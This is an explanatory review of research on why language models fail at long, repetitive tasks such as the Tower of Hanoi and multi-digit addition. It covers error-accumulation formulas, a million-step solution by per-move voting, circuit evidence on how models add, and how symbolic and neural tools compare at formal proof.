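Adding one disk to the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes occasional errors can go from usually solving the puzzle to almost always failing after only a few disks are added. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer this kind of explanation for errors on long, repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and this puzzle. They assume that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

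Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can go. If *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

Suppose that *c* is the number of moves, and choose *r* so that a model solves half of all seven-disk puzzles. The formula then gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99.9% |
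| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 16% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

This looks like a collapse, but the imagined model follows the same procedure at every size.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted many of the results closely, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. A simpler formula, in which every output token has the same independent chance of being wrong, did not fit well. Neither formula explains why a model would make its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, so noise is probably not the only cause of the errors.

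Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy fell abruptly once puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning did not reliably help. They conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, arguing that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were running a real algorithm. But they also note, in discussing the Tower of Hanoi, that a constant error rate per move leads to a sharp collapse, so either a heuristic or an algorithm carried out with occasional slips could produce the abrupt fall.

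These tests don't establish how many disks the strongest models of late 2026 can handle, because newer models have replaced even GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A limit measured in disks also greatly understates progress. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of completing about 69 moves without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 690, which is enough for only three or four more disks.

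### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced a single move and the resulting position, and software passed that position to the next call. Relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

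The system corrects errors by voting. It samples answers for the same move until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99%, taking a single sample per move would almost certainly lead to an error within the first thousand moves. Assuming that samples err independently, the chance of completing all the moves is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The system also discards badly formatted or otherwise suspicious replies, because they tend to contain mistakes that voting would not catch.

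The result is strong evidence that language models can perform the individual steps. Software repeats those steps, as in the designs that train a network on one reduction step, and here it uses a loop with no waiting calls. Judging by its worked example, *Planning with Transformers* (2026) uses recursion instead, with the model adding calls to a written list and expanding them one at a time.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also broke the puzzle into pieces, but they asked for several moves at a time and didn't use voting, so one mistake ended a run. The contrast suggests that the reliability of each step matters more than the length of the whole answer.

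### Inside a large model

Correct moves and sums do not show how a model computes them. Quirke and colleagues summarise a 2025 circuit analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using a combination of lookup tables and magnitude estimates. The small addition models instead use an exact digit-by-digit algorithm.

A model can add two numbers without carrying by combining a lookup table with a rough estimate of the sum. To add 36 and 59, it looks up 6 + 9 to get the last digit, 5. The answer must then be 85, 95, 105 or another number ending in 5, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to choose 95.

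This shortcut is harder to use on long numbers, because the estimate has to stay accurate to within 5 as the sum grows. A model needs another way to work out long carries, such as writing out the columns. Raju and Netrapalli found some evidence that large models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic, which would make it hard to reconstruct a single one.

No one appears to have reconstructed a recursive procedure from the internals of a large language model. This is difficult partly because a reasoning model spreads its work over thousands of tokens, while most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time. Shojaee and colleagues also could access most of their models only through an interface that hides the internals.

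Researchers could also intervene on a model's written working by changing the recorded position of a disk halfway through the solution and checking whether the next moves follow from the altered position. This would resemble planting an `X1` in the output of a successor model. It would show whether the model uses the state it has written down, but not how it chooses each move.

### Symbolic tools and neural ones

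Zhang and colleagues studied structural recursion in 2023 partly because, they claimed, symbolic tools were still better than neural ones at working out how datatypes relate to one another and at emulating what programs do. They acknowledged that some of the best tools for writing, repairing and verifying programs already relied on neural networks.

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, so the view that symbolic systems are generally better at formal proof is out of date. Symbolic software is still essential to this work, because a proof assistant checks every step and an error by the neural network can't make a false proof pass. The network searches for the proof and can try again when the checker rejects an attempt.

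The checked proofs are much weaker evidence about whether networks can emulate programs. A network can write a correct proof about a recursive function without being able to calculate the function's output for a large input. An ordinary interpreter can calculate that output exactly with very little compute, so a language model with access to one has little reason to trace a long recursion in text.

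A more direct test is needed to determine whether neural tools have also caught up at relating datatypes. One could give a language model and a proof-repair tool the same library about unary numbers, ask both to convert it to binary, and check the results with a proof assistant. The model would have to write a program for the binary successor function, but would not have to emulate the function.
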